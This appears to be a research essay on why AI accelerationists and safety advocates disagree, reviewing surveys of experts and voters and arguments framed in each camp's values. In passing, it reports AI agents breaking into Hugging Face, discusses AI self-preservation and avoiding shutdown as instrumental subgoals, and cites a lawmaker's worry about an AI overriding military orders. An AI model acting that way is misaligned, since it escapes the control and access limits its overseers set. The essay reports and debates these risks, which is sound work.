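The forecasters disagreed about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, and people who work on AI are also divided on that question. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 academics, industry engineers and safety researchers to rate statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each group's average.

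| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
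| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that someone could always switch off a misbehaving system. They also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge and wanted more caution.

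The groups in the table differ most on what AI will be like, which is a question of fact. All three agreed on average that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and industry respondents were the most likely to reject the idea that safety work wastes time. So telling these engineers that safety matters would mostly repeat what they already believe.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas explains much of the skepticism about AI risks. One example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in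 answers.

More information also had little effect. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short readings. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and one was an ordinary magazine article about preventing misuse. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the change could be due to chance. The forecasters who argued for eight weeks also changed their views little, although they had read much more. People who already worry about AI probably read more about it, which would produce the same correlation.

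The sample also does not represent AI experts in general well. About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and only 87 respondents continued past the reading. Safety researchers made up 9 percent of the sample, about ten people, and most of them came from the fellowship program in which Field carried out the survey.

### What safety researchers value

Field's survey and the forecasting project included few questions about moral values. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, measured them directly in 2024. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the company's results from about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The questions came from the moral foundations questionnaire, but AE Studio grouped the answers into compassion,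 liberty and traditionalism. Traditionalism covers much of what the binding foundations cover.

Effective altruists and alignment researchers both scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism, with effective altruists scoring higher on compassion. Scores on liberty varied widely around the middle, with alignment researchers leaning toward it and effective altruists leaning away. More than 60 percent of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

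The researchers then used a machine-learning model to predict opinions from personality and moral scores. The liberty score was the most useful predictor of answers to the question about a pause. This is the clearest sign that values affect opinions about slowing AI, even among people who work on safety. However, AE Studio reports only how much the score helped the model, not the direction of the effect. Presumably, people who prize liberty were less willing to support a pause.

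Alignment researchers also misjudged one another. They expected their colleagues to see safety research and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible, but most did not. Since even colleagues made this mistake, accelerationists may well misjudge alignment researchers too.

AE Studio recruited volunteers through two online forums and did not survey accelerationists, so these results describe only one side. Almost nobody in either sample was conservative.

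Sharing a movement's moral principles does not guarantee sharing its view of AI. Someone can accept effective altruism's commitment to evidence and impartiality and still want AI built faster, for reasons that are mostly factual:

- AI systems with goals of their own might find it more profitable to trade with people under existing laws than to overthrow governments.
- Today's models seem to learn ordinary human morality fairly well, and checking an AI system's work is usually easier than producing it. People might therefore be able to supervise systems slightly smarter than themselves, then use those to help supervise the next ones.
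- Governments have tended to overregulate new technologies, so campaigning for more rules might push them past the best level.

Other reasons for supporting speed are about values. People who expect advanced AI to be conscious may see no good reason to put human interests above its own. They may also give extra weight to people alive today, who would benefit most from a cure for aging. But many of them would refuse a cure that greatly raised the chance of extinction, so their support for speed still depends on believing that the risk is small. Appealing to impartiality would have little effect on them, because they already accept it.

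### What the public values

Values play a clearer role in larger surveys of the public, although these ask about ordinary uses of AI rather than catastrophe. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 computing master's students, most of whom worked in technology. The spring 2021 survey covered AI in general and six applications, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

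They measured four cultural values:

- individualism, the belief that people should look after themselves without interference from society
- egalitarianism, a preference for more equality between groups
- risk aversion in everyday life
- techno-skepticism, which is distrust of new technology and of the people who make it

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared statistical models with and without links from these values to the general public's opinions about AI. Including the links raised the explained share of variation in support for government regulation from 8 to 20 percent, and in the belief that AI would benefit society from 11 to 26 percent. Values therefore help explain these opinions, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

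People who expected more benefit from AI were much more willing to see it used, but this expectation had little effect on their support for regulation. The technology workers were 1.17 points more enthusiastic than the public about using AI on a five-point scale, yet the two groups supported government regulation equally. If the same holds for more advanced systems, convincing people of AI's benefits may do little to change their views on regulating it.

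Even the cultural values partly reflect beliefs about facts. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured techno-skepticism with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable," which someone could agree with because of what they have seen. In *Conditional Values*, a much larger study from October 2026, Flanders and Nungsari found a similar overlap in answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of thinking that AI is good for humanity, and that optimism combines a liking for progress with an expectation that it will turn out well.

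Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions about AI. The share who viewed AI favorably ranged only from 49 to 62 percent across the groups, and most of the variation in views was within groups. A persuader who knew a person's broad values would therefore know little about that person's view of AI.

### How much each source attributes to values

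The sources measured different things, so their results cannot be combined into a single percentage. The table shows what each source found about four possible causes of disagreement.

| Source | Facts | Values | Trust | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | A large part, mostly about AI's goals and society's response | Not measured | A large part, since each group discounted the other's experts | A large part, since the groups were close over 1,000 years |
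| Field | The main part, whether AI will be a tool or an agent | Hardly measured | Not measured | Some, since 42 percent thought AGI too distant to worry about |
| AE Studio | Not compared with values | Liberty best predicts researchers' views on a pause | Not measured | Not linked to views on a pause |
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | Expected benefits affect support for use, but hardly affect support for regulation | A moderate part, especially for regulation | Included in techno-skepticism | Not measured |

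The evidence suggests that the camps disagree about whether advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe mainly because they differ over facts, time horizon and trust. Values matter more in their disagreement about whether governments should regulate or pause AI. This fits the break-even test, in which values matter most when people are unsure whether a delay would do much good.

No source measured both the values and the forecasts of accelerationists and safety advocates, so it is still uncertain how much of their disagreement comes from each. Both camps probably at least want to prevent suffering and death, since earlier research found that most people rank care first. A safety advocate therefore has more reason to reframe an argument about how to slow AI than an argument about how dangerous it is. For example, someone worried about government power may accept a pause that protects individual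 freedom, but only if they already think AI is dangerous enough to justify one.

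## What happened when AI risk was argued in the audience's own values?

Nobody seems to have tested whether arguments matched to accelerationists' values can persuade them. The closest tests used American voters, and one company tried the approach on Republican lawmakers. Most of the organizations involved wanted stronger protection against AI's harms, which gave them a reason to look for messages that favored safety.

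### Executives' warnings and a real break-in

In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reaction to a message as they listen. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that started with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and moved on to catastrophic risks. The script ended with six policies, including government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips.

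The main reason the first version gave listeners to fear a catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of one while running AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so an advocate who wants a kill switch may not have to persuade people that AI could cause extinction first.

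Between the rounds, full details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the new script worked with men and women of both ideologies.

The account of the break-in persuaded people with a fact rather than an appeal to conservative or liberal values. The skeptical forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' project had also said that demonstrations would move them more than theory. But Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. The second version admitted that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, which scored much better. The firm doesn't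 name its client. It also doesn't say how many people took part or give any scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Conservatives and liberals differed more over how to regulate AI. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and disliked the idea of "more regulation", but grudgingly accepted specific rules. They worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Some conservative men feared that the United States would restrain itself while China did not, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals also accepted the rules, though some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them.

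Engagious also tested a techno-optimist script, which did badly. Participants did not believe its promises about health, long life, food and the economy, or that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. The firm calls this the "opposition" script, which suggests that its client wanted safety rules, so an accelerationist might have written a better one.

### Practical worries and moral values

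Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared a wider range of messages to find out which would make people act, for instance by signing a petition. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public to demand rules that reduce AI risk. The team wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

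Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. A message's theme mattered more than its form, such as a warning of risk, an appeal to consensus or a story.

The method only ranks messages against one another, so existential risk could come last and still persuade some people. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. They attribute the weak result partly to people's reluctance to think about death, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI.

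Most of these messages appealed to practical worries about what might happen to a person or their family, such as losing a job, rather than to moral values, which are standards for judging right and wrong, such as fairness. Someone can fear for their job without thinking that anyone has wronged them. Trippenbach and colleagues changed the danger between messages. To test moral reframing, researchers would have to keep the danger the same and change only the value, for example by presenting mass unemployment as unfair to workers in one text and as a betrayal of the nation in another.

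Children's safety is a practical worry for parents, but people without children also ranked it second, which suggests that it appeals to the value of care as well. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, relies on a similar mixture of practical and moral concerns. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), he is betting that children's safety, fear for jobs and rising costs can turn his party against large technology companies.

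Appealing to practical worries can win support for a rule without changing anyone's view of catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about current harms will lead to safety testing and independent audits, which would also guard against catastrophes. They concede that it might instead lead to shallow measures such as parental controls. Either way, an accelerationist who agreed to protect children from chatbots would not have changed their mind about slowing AI.

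The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that campaigns against federal attempts to block state AI laws, tested statements with more moral content. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), it showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations from five public figures without naming the speakers.

| Speaker | Main claim | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must use moral judgment and respect justice, solidarity and life | 60% |
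| Josh Hawley | AI harms working people and strengthens a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI | The United States should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilization has made, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

Of the three optimistic statements, only Andreessen's described AI as a moral duty, and it divided people most. Thirty-one percent disagreed with it, compared with 21 percent for Sacks's and 18 percent for Altman's. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans like AI as a tool for science but feel no moral obligation to advance it. This is plausible, but the quotations differed in many other ways. Andreessen also made the boldest claim about AI's importance, and the Pope asked for nothing an accelerationist would have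 to reject.

Hiding the speakers' names was a useful precaution, but Toscano and Stone measured only agreement. They had no comparison group, so the figures do not show that any statement changed a reader's view of AI.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, went much further in appealing to conservative values. At the National Conservatism conference in September 2025, he urged a holy war against AI developers, calling them "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith." The phrase appeals to both loyalty and purity. According to *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, an online post with excerpts from The Verge's reporting, Miller later confronted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, and argued that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism. Nobody measured what the audience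 thought. A speech like this might rally conservatives against AI companies, but calling developers traitors gives someone like Sankar little reason to reconsider.

### AE Studio's case to Republican lawmakers

AE Studio, the company that surveyed alignment researchers, made the most deliberate attempt to argue for AI safety from conservative values. It described the attempt in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published in November 2024, just after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Almost none of the people it had surveyed were conservative, so it thought few others would make this case.

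AE Studio argued in four steps:

- Conservatives want to preserve civilization's institutions and achievements, and preventing AI from destroying or disempowering humanity is the most basic way to do so.
- Alignment makes AI more useful as well as safer, because people can rely on a system that does what they intend.
- Research on alignment would therefore help the United States to stay ahead of China. An AI that no one controls would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one.
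- The government should fund a large research effort, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and rely on light regulation.

The first step appeals to tradition, which belongs to the authority foundation, and the third appeals to loyalty. The second is a factual claim on which the rest depends. Safety researchers use "alignment tax" for the extra cost or lost capability of making a system safe. AE Studio hoped for a negative alignment tax, meaning that safety techniques would make systems more capable.

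AE Studio changed the position it argued for as well as the reasons, so this was not purely moral reframing. It told Republicans that alignment "doesn't require slowing progress," whereas most of the alignment researchers it had surveyed wanted a pause or a dramatic slowdown. Some of the lawmakers' interest may have come from hearing a less demanding proposal.

AE Studio reported that members of Congress, senior staff and think-tank researchers were receptive. Its representatives first explained how little anyone understands about the inner workings of AI models, then described security failures at leading laboratories and China's theft of technology. Some lawmakers then suggested their own steps, such as more money for the government's AI safety institute. AE Studio credits its success partly to being accepted as conservative-leaning, and advises others to send genuine conservatives rather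 than people pretending to be.

The company judged its own work and had no comparison group. It also had a financial interest, as it acknowledged in a footnote, because it does the kind of research it wanted the government to fund. Its founder, Judd Rosenblatt, says in Ami Magazine's *Judd Rosenblatt // Agency Enterprise Studio* (2025) that another motive is to make sure AI "doesn't kill all of humanity."

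Readers of the online post disagreed about the approach. One called it perhaps the most important alignment idea in a while. The most detailed objection was that telling policymakers there is no need to slow down would mislead them. The commenter accepted that the ability to behave well makes a system more useful. But they argued that the hard part with very powerful systems will be getting the systems to use that ability, and that companies may not profit from solving this. They thought Republicans were more likely to accept large costs for safety than researchers were to find a safety method that paid for itself, and offered odds of at least ten to one.

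One commenter, a moderate who votes for conservatives and doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, agreed with the first step of the argument, that opposing human disempowerment is conservative. But the commenter said most conservatives find the danger very unlikely and are used to ignoring what they see as exaggerated warnings from the left. The commenter also suspected that "alignment" meant aligning AI with left-leaning companies instead of with its users.

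*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a congressional roundtable where Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, raised a related worry about whose values AI will follow. He was concerned that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. An advocate who promises conservatives a moral AI could therefore alarm some of them.

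Another reader asked how many ordinary conservatives AE Studio had talked to, since the post never mentioned Christianity. The company replied that it was trying to persuade policymakers in Washington, who are not typical conservatives. A third feared that any mention of ideology would turn AI safety into a partisan issue. AE Studio answered that this was already happening, because the left had mixed safety with social causes and the right had begun to dismiss it as "woke." Much of the discussion then turned into an argument about transgender pronouns and whether the safety community had driven conservatives away.

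AE Studio still makes the case, now calling alignment a "national asset", and says it works with senior officials in Congress, the White House and defense agencies. That shows it has access, but any particular policy is hard to trace to its argument. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon, asked the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that most of the White House still preferred light regulation.

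Opponents have attacked later campaigns of this kind by questioning who is behind them. The Humans First campaign is aimed at supporters of Trump's MAGA movement but began among effective altruists. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, an America First group called the Bull Moose Project accuses the wider movement behind the campaign of hiring Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover" while its staff, donors and aims remain mostly Democratic. Someone who believes this will probably discount the argument, however well it fits their values.

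### Why AI has not divided voters by party

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues studied why AI had not become a partisan issue. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned some to read one of three statements about AI and automation by a fictional politician. The optimistic statement promised more productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer and worse jobs, and the balanced one combined the two. A control group read no statement.

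In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Participants also said whether they would sign one of three petitions, which matched the three statements. In the control group, 45 percent were willing. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced this share by about 3 points, while the pessimistic one made no clear difference.

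The statements also tended to weaken people's existing opinions. Among people willing to sign a petition, those who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were more likely to choose the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians gain little by taking an extreme position on AI, especially when nobody yet knows who will benefit or lose from it. The statements' effects did not differ significantly between people on the left and right. When the researchers contacted 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

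The statements were about jobs, not catastrophe, and Battiston and colleagues did not match them to anyone's values. But later American surveys also show little difference between the parties. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Cobb County Courier) describes a 2025 survey in which 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said AI would threaten humanity's future. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans in the same survey wanted guardrails.

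People's views on regulating AI differ more by how dangerous they think it is than by ideology. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which people chose between different ways of regulating AI. The researchers expected people on the left to prefer government regulation to company self-regulation, but left and right differed only modestly. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a much stronger preference for rules that put safety ahead of innovation.

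This is a problem for a technique that uses party to guess what people value and whether they oppose a position. Same-sex marriage suited moral reframing because conservatives opposed it more than liberals did. But an advocate who sends Republicans a patriotic argument for AI safety rules will mostly reach people who already want such rules. The argument might still make the issue more important to them, but it would not win over opponents.

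Party affiliation could be a more useful guide for reaching officials, although the split among them is within the Republican coalition rather than between the parties. In The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, Bannon says that accelerationists have "deep roots" in the White House technology office, and names Sacks and Musk as allies. Hawley belongs to the same party but wants stricter rules. Knowing that an official is a Republican is therefore little help in choosing which argument to use.

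### Evidence on people who favor faster AI

The voters and politicians in these tests were not accelerationists. Only 8 percent of voters in Toscano and Stone's survey chose "exciting" as the best description of AI. People who like using AI don't necessarily want fewer rules. Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group they call Tech-Positive Urbanites, who use AI enthusiastically and trust it more than most people do, but are unusually worried about losing their jobs to it.

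In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic and balanced statements made people more likely to mention job losses, and most of that change came from participants who were optimistic about AI's effect on work. This suggests that people with a favorable view of AI can respond to a warning, at least briefly. But being hopeful about jobs is a much weaker commitment than believing that AI should be built as fast as possible.

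Field's survey came closer to testing accelerationists, because some of the AI experts who took it wanted more powerful systems as soon as possible. The short readings barely changed the experts' opinions, but Field had not matched them to the experts' values. The experts found the excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, the most convincing, so technical experts may respond to a respected member of their own field.

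Field also asked readers what they found implausible or problematic, and published four of the answers. Three objected to the evidence, mainly to making predictions by extending past trends. The fourth complained that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions while enemy nations overtook it. An appeal to national strength might have answered the fourth reader's complaint, but not the objections to the evidence.

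## What would an argument in the other camp's values look like?

Nobody has measured accelerationists' moral values, so anyone who wants to argue from those values has to infer them from what accelerationists write. A particular listener's values are still a guess, and wrong guesses backfired in some of the climate experiments. But leading figures in both camps have said plainly what they want.

### What accelerationists say they value

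Marc Andreessen puts growth first in the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He writes that the world's population could expand to 50 billion or more, and far beyond that as people settle other planets (quoted in Jones 2023). Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) later describe the manifesto as a case for technology as a force for growth, progress and abundance.

Andreessen also appeals to the value of human life. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes him as saying that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI can save lives "if we let it." 404 Media quotes his harshest claims, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder."

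Freedom to build is partly a means to these ends. In extracts in AI for Less Suffering, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that a technology's creators capture only about 2 percent of its economic value. If so, almost all the economic loss from restricting builders falls on everyone else. TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* reports that he also counts risk management, social responsibility and "cartels" among his enemies. Jezos and bayeslord value freedom to experiment because they think a civilization that stops experimenting stops adapting.

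Accelerationists also want power over AI to be dispersed. In a June 2022 post quoted by Know Your Meme, Beff Jezos wrote that the movement arose because engineers were fed up with "technocrats and authoritarians" trying to become the "gatekeepers and controllers" of AI's power. Jezos and bayeslord add that a system run from the top cannot cope when its leaders become corrupt. Neither freedom nor dispersed power is among the five moral foundations, so a persuader who relied only on those five would miss much of what accelerationists care about.

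### What safety advocates say they value

Safety advocates' best-known statement is about preventing harm. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter appealed to both caution and public consent. It said that developers should build such systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that unelected technology leaders should not make that decision. In October 2025, the institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that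 it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Dario Amodei holds a milder version of these values. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that Anthropic has tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit," and that society "must have a say" in how people use AI. But he thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

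Both camps say they are trying to save lives. They differ more over who should bear the burden of proof. Safety advocates want developers to show that a system is safe before they build it, while accelerationists want regulators to show that it is dangerous before they interfere.

Alex Danco, a writer at Andreessen's investment firm, is one of the few accelerationists who have tried to describe the other camp's values. In *Builders, Solvers and Cynics* (Danco, 2025), he says a good citizen should ask which "value systems or psychological drives" move the opposition. He borrows the economist Thomas Sowell's distinction between two kinds of people and calls them Builders and Solvers. But he describes the opposition as "reactionary anti-tech sentiment," which doesn't fit the safety advocates who build AI for a living.

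### A catastrophe would end progress

A safety advocate who wanted to argue from the value of growth could reason like this:

- Value: it is good for civilization to grow, and to go on growing for a long time.
- Fact: an AI catastrophe could end that growth for good.
- Fact: slowing AI for a year or two would make such a catastrophe less likely.
- Fact: the slowdown would end, and growth would then resume.

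Whether the conclusion follows depends on the size of each effect, as in the break-even test for lives. Suppose civilization could keep growing for another 1,000 years, and that each year counts equally. A year's delay then costs about 0.1 percent of the total. If the slowdown became permanent, nearly everything would be lost, since Jezos and bayeslord see a civilization held in place as a catastrophe too. Slowing down for a year is therefore worth it roughly when:

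fall in the chance of catastrophe > 0.1 percentage points + chance that the slowdown becomes permanent

Almost any real gain in safety would justify a delay that had no chance of becoming permanent, but a delay with a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. Andreessen would probably put the chance of permanence high. He blames the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be shown to be harmless before it is used, for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power. A rule with a fixed expiry date might persuade someone like him more than further evidence that AI is dangerous.

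Jezos and bayeslord define growth differently. They would not mind if machines carried it on without us, so human extinction would not end progress as they see it. A safety advocate might reply that the machines could be unconscious, and so fill the universe with activity that nobody experiences. Jezos and bayeslord have already answered that there is "no need to worry" about such "zombie" intelligence, because conscious forms would outcompete it. That is a factual claim, and they offer no evidence for it.

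A better reply starts from Jezos and bayeslord's own use of Fisher's theorem, by which a population adapts faster when its members vary more. Selection can favor conscious minds only while different minds are competing. An AI system that took control of everything would end that competition, and with it the variety they prize. They could answer that no single system would ever take control, since central control of a complex world always fails. The two sides would then disagree about whether one system could do so, and appeals to value won't settle that.

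### Unchecked AI could concentrate power

The argument from dispersed power needs no agreement about extinction:

- Value: no small group should control AI's power.
- Fact: AI now helps to build better AI, so the first laboratory or state to automate that work could gain a lead nobody else could close.
- Fact: outside evaluators, and limits on how fast a laboratory may use one model to build the next, would make this less likely.
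- Fact: the officials who enforced these rules would not become an even greater concentration of power.

This argument fits accelerationist values more closely than the argument about growth does, because it appeals to a value Jezos himself stated when he objected to gatekeepers. The conclusion follows if all the factual claims are true, but an accelerationist would probably deny the last one, because a government evaluator with the power to block a model looks like a gatekeeper to someone who distrusts gatekeepers.

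An accelerationist could also appeal to a dislike of concentrated power to support a different policy, letting anyone download the most capable models. According to Capital Brief, Amodei agreed with much of an open letter in favor of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify), but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Researchers can study whether attackers or defenders gain more, and people who share a dislike of concentrated power could disagree about the answer.

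### Delay costs the lives that earlier cures would save

An accelerationist can start from the concern for life that safety advocates already profess:

- Value: a preventable death is a serious harm, even if it results from something people failed to build.
- Fact: more capable AI would bring cures sooner.
- Fact: slowing AI would delay those cures.
- Fact: the delay would cost more lives than the added safety would save.

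Amodei shows that a safety advocate can readily accept the value. He lost his father a few years before a cure arrived, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He agrees that AI would speed up cures but still wants to slow down, because he rejects the claim that delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. He thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

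Safety advocates could also question how long Amodei's proposal would delay cures. It would slow the improvement of the most powerful models, but medical researchers could keep using the ones they have. Kapoor and colleagues argue that steps such as clinical trials delay new treatments more than the models' limits do. If they are right, slowing the models would delay cures by less than the length of the slowdown. An accelerationist could answer that better models might also shorten the trials.

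Two other values could lead a safety advocate to reject the conclusion even if the numbers supported it. One is caution about irreversible outcomes, since extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. The other is consent, since most people have not agreed to risk a catastrophe. The consent argument is weaker than it first seems, because patients who are dying now have not agreed to wait either.

Andreessen's word "murder" weakens an argument that would otherwise suit safety advocates. They already care about preventable deaths, so he does not need to accuse them of causing any. The accusation also implies that failing to develop a cure is as bad as killing someone, a claim many people would reject whatever they think of AI.

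### A pause by careful developers helps careless ones

Another argument for speed appeals to safety itself:

- Value: preventing a catastrophe matters more than keeping one's own hands clean.
- Fact: if careful developers paused, careless ones would carry on and take the lead.
- Fact: the leading developers have the most influence on how safely people build AI.

Careful developers therefore should not pause alone, and many safety advocates already agree. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also says a company can do more to move others toward safer practices when it is ahead, though being ahead speeds up the whole field.

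The argument does not count against a slowdown that everyone joins, which the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want to make possible. To persuade them to give up on that, an accelerationist would have to show that it cannot work, for instance because nobody could check whether China was complying.

Safety advocates might also ask whether the careful developers are careful enough for their lead to be worth protecting. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Some safety advocates would reject the value itself, because they think it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives even if someone more reckless would otherwise do it.

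A small slowdown by one company may be possible without losing the lead. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its releases (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Six weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would help, so it is weak evidence of how long a careful company could hold back.

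### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made the best-known attempt to argue for caution from accelerationist values. His essay *My techno-optimism* appeared in November 2023, a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and he wants people to speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack, such as protection against pandemics and more secure software. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

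Accelerationists can act on much of d/acc by building things rather than stopping, and they don't have to accept a regulator to work on better vaccines. Buterin also treats concentrated power as a danger in its own right, whether a company or a government holds it. In all nine online polls he reported, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolize it. The respondents were people who follow him online, and they had only those two options, so the polls don't show what accelerationists in general would choose. But they suggest that the argument for dispersing power can win agreement to a delay among people who like technology.

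In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin considered what to do if defensive technology was not enough. He first suggested legal liability for the harm AI causes. If something stronger was needed, he suggested chips that could keep running only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. The signatures would cover all the chips or none, so no government could switch off its rivals' machines and keep its own running.

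That last feature is moral reframing applied to the design of a policy. Buterin changed both the mechanism and the reasons for it to suit people who fear gatekeepers. Jezos and bayeslord would probably still object, since three international bodies with a shared off switch are a form of top-down control. The milder parts of d/acc depend on the disputed assumption that defenders can keep up with attackers once AI is very capable.

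### Dario Amodei's appeals to American values

Amodei has made his appeals to an audience that already suspected him. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI and crypto czar, wrote that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by making them too expensive for smaller competitors. Sacks also blamed the company for state rules that he said were damaging startups.

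A week later, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied in the administration's own terms. He quoted Vice President JD Vance's view that AI will probably both help and hurt, and that "we should be trying to maximize as much of the good" and minimize the bad. He mentioned a $200 million defense contract and praised the president's AI Action Plan. He also used the worry about China to support his own position, arguing that selling American chips to Chinese data centers threatens America's lead more than a state safety law does.

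Some of Amodei's points were evidence rather than appeals to loyalty. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption to protect startups. The exemption answers the charge about startups, at least for that law. Anthropic had also stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese control, which cost it revenue.

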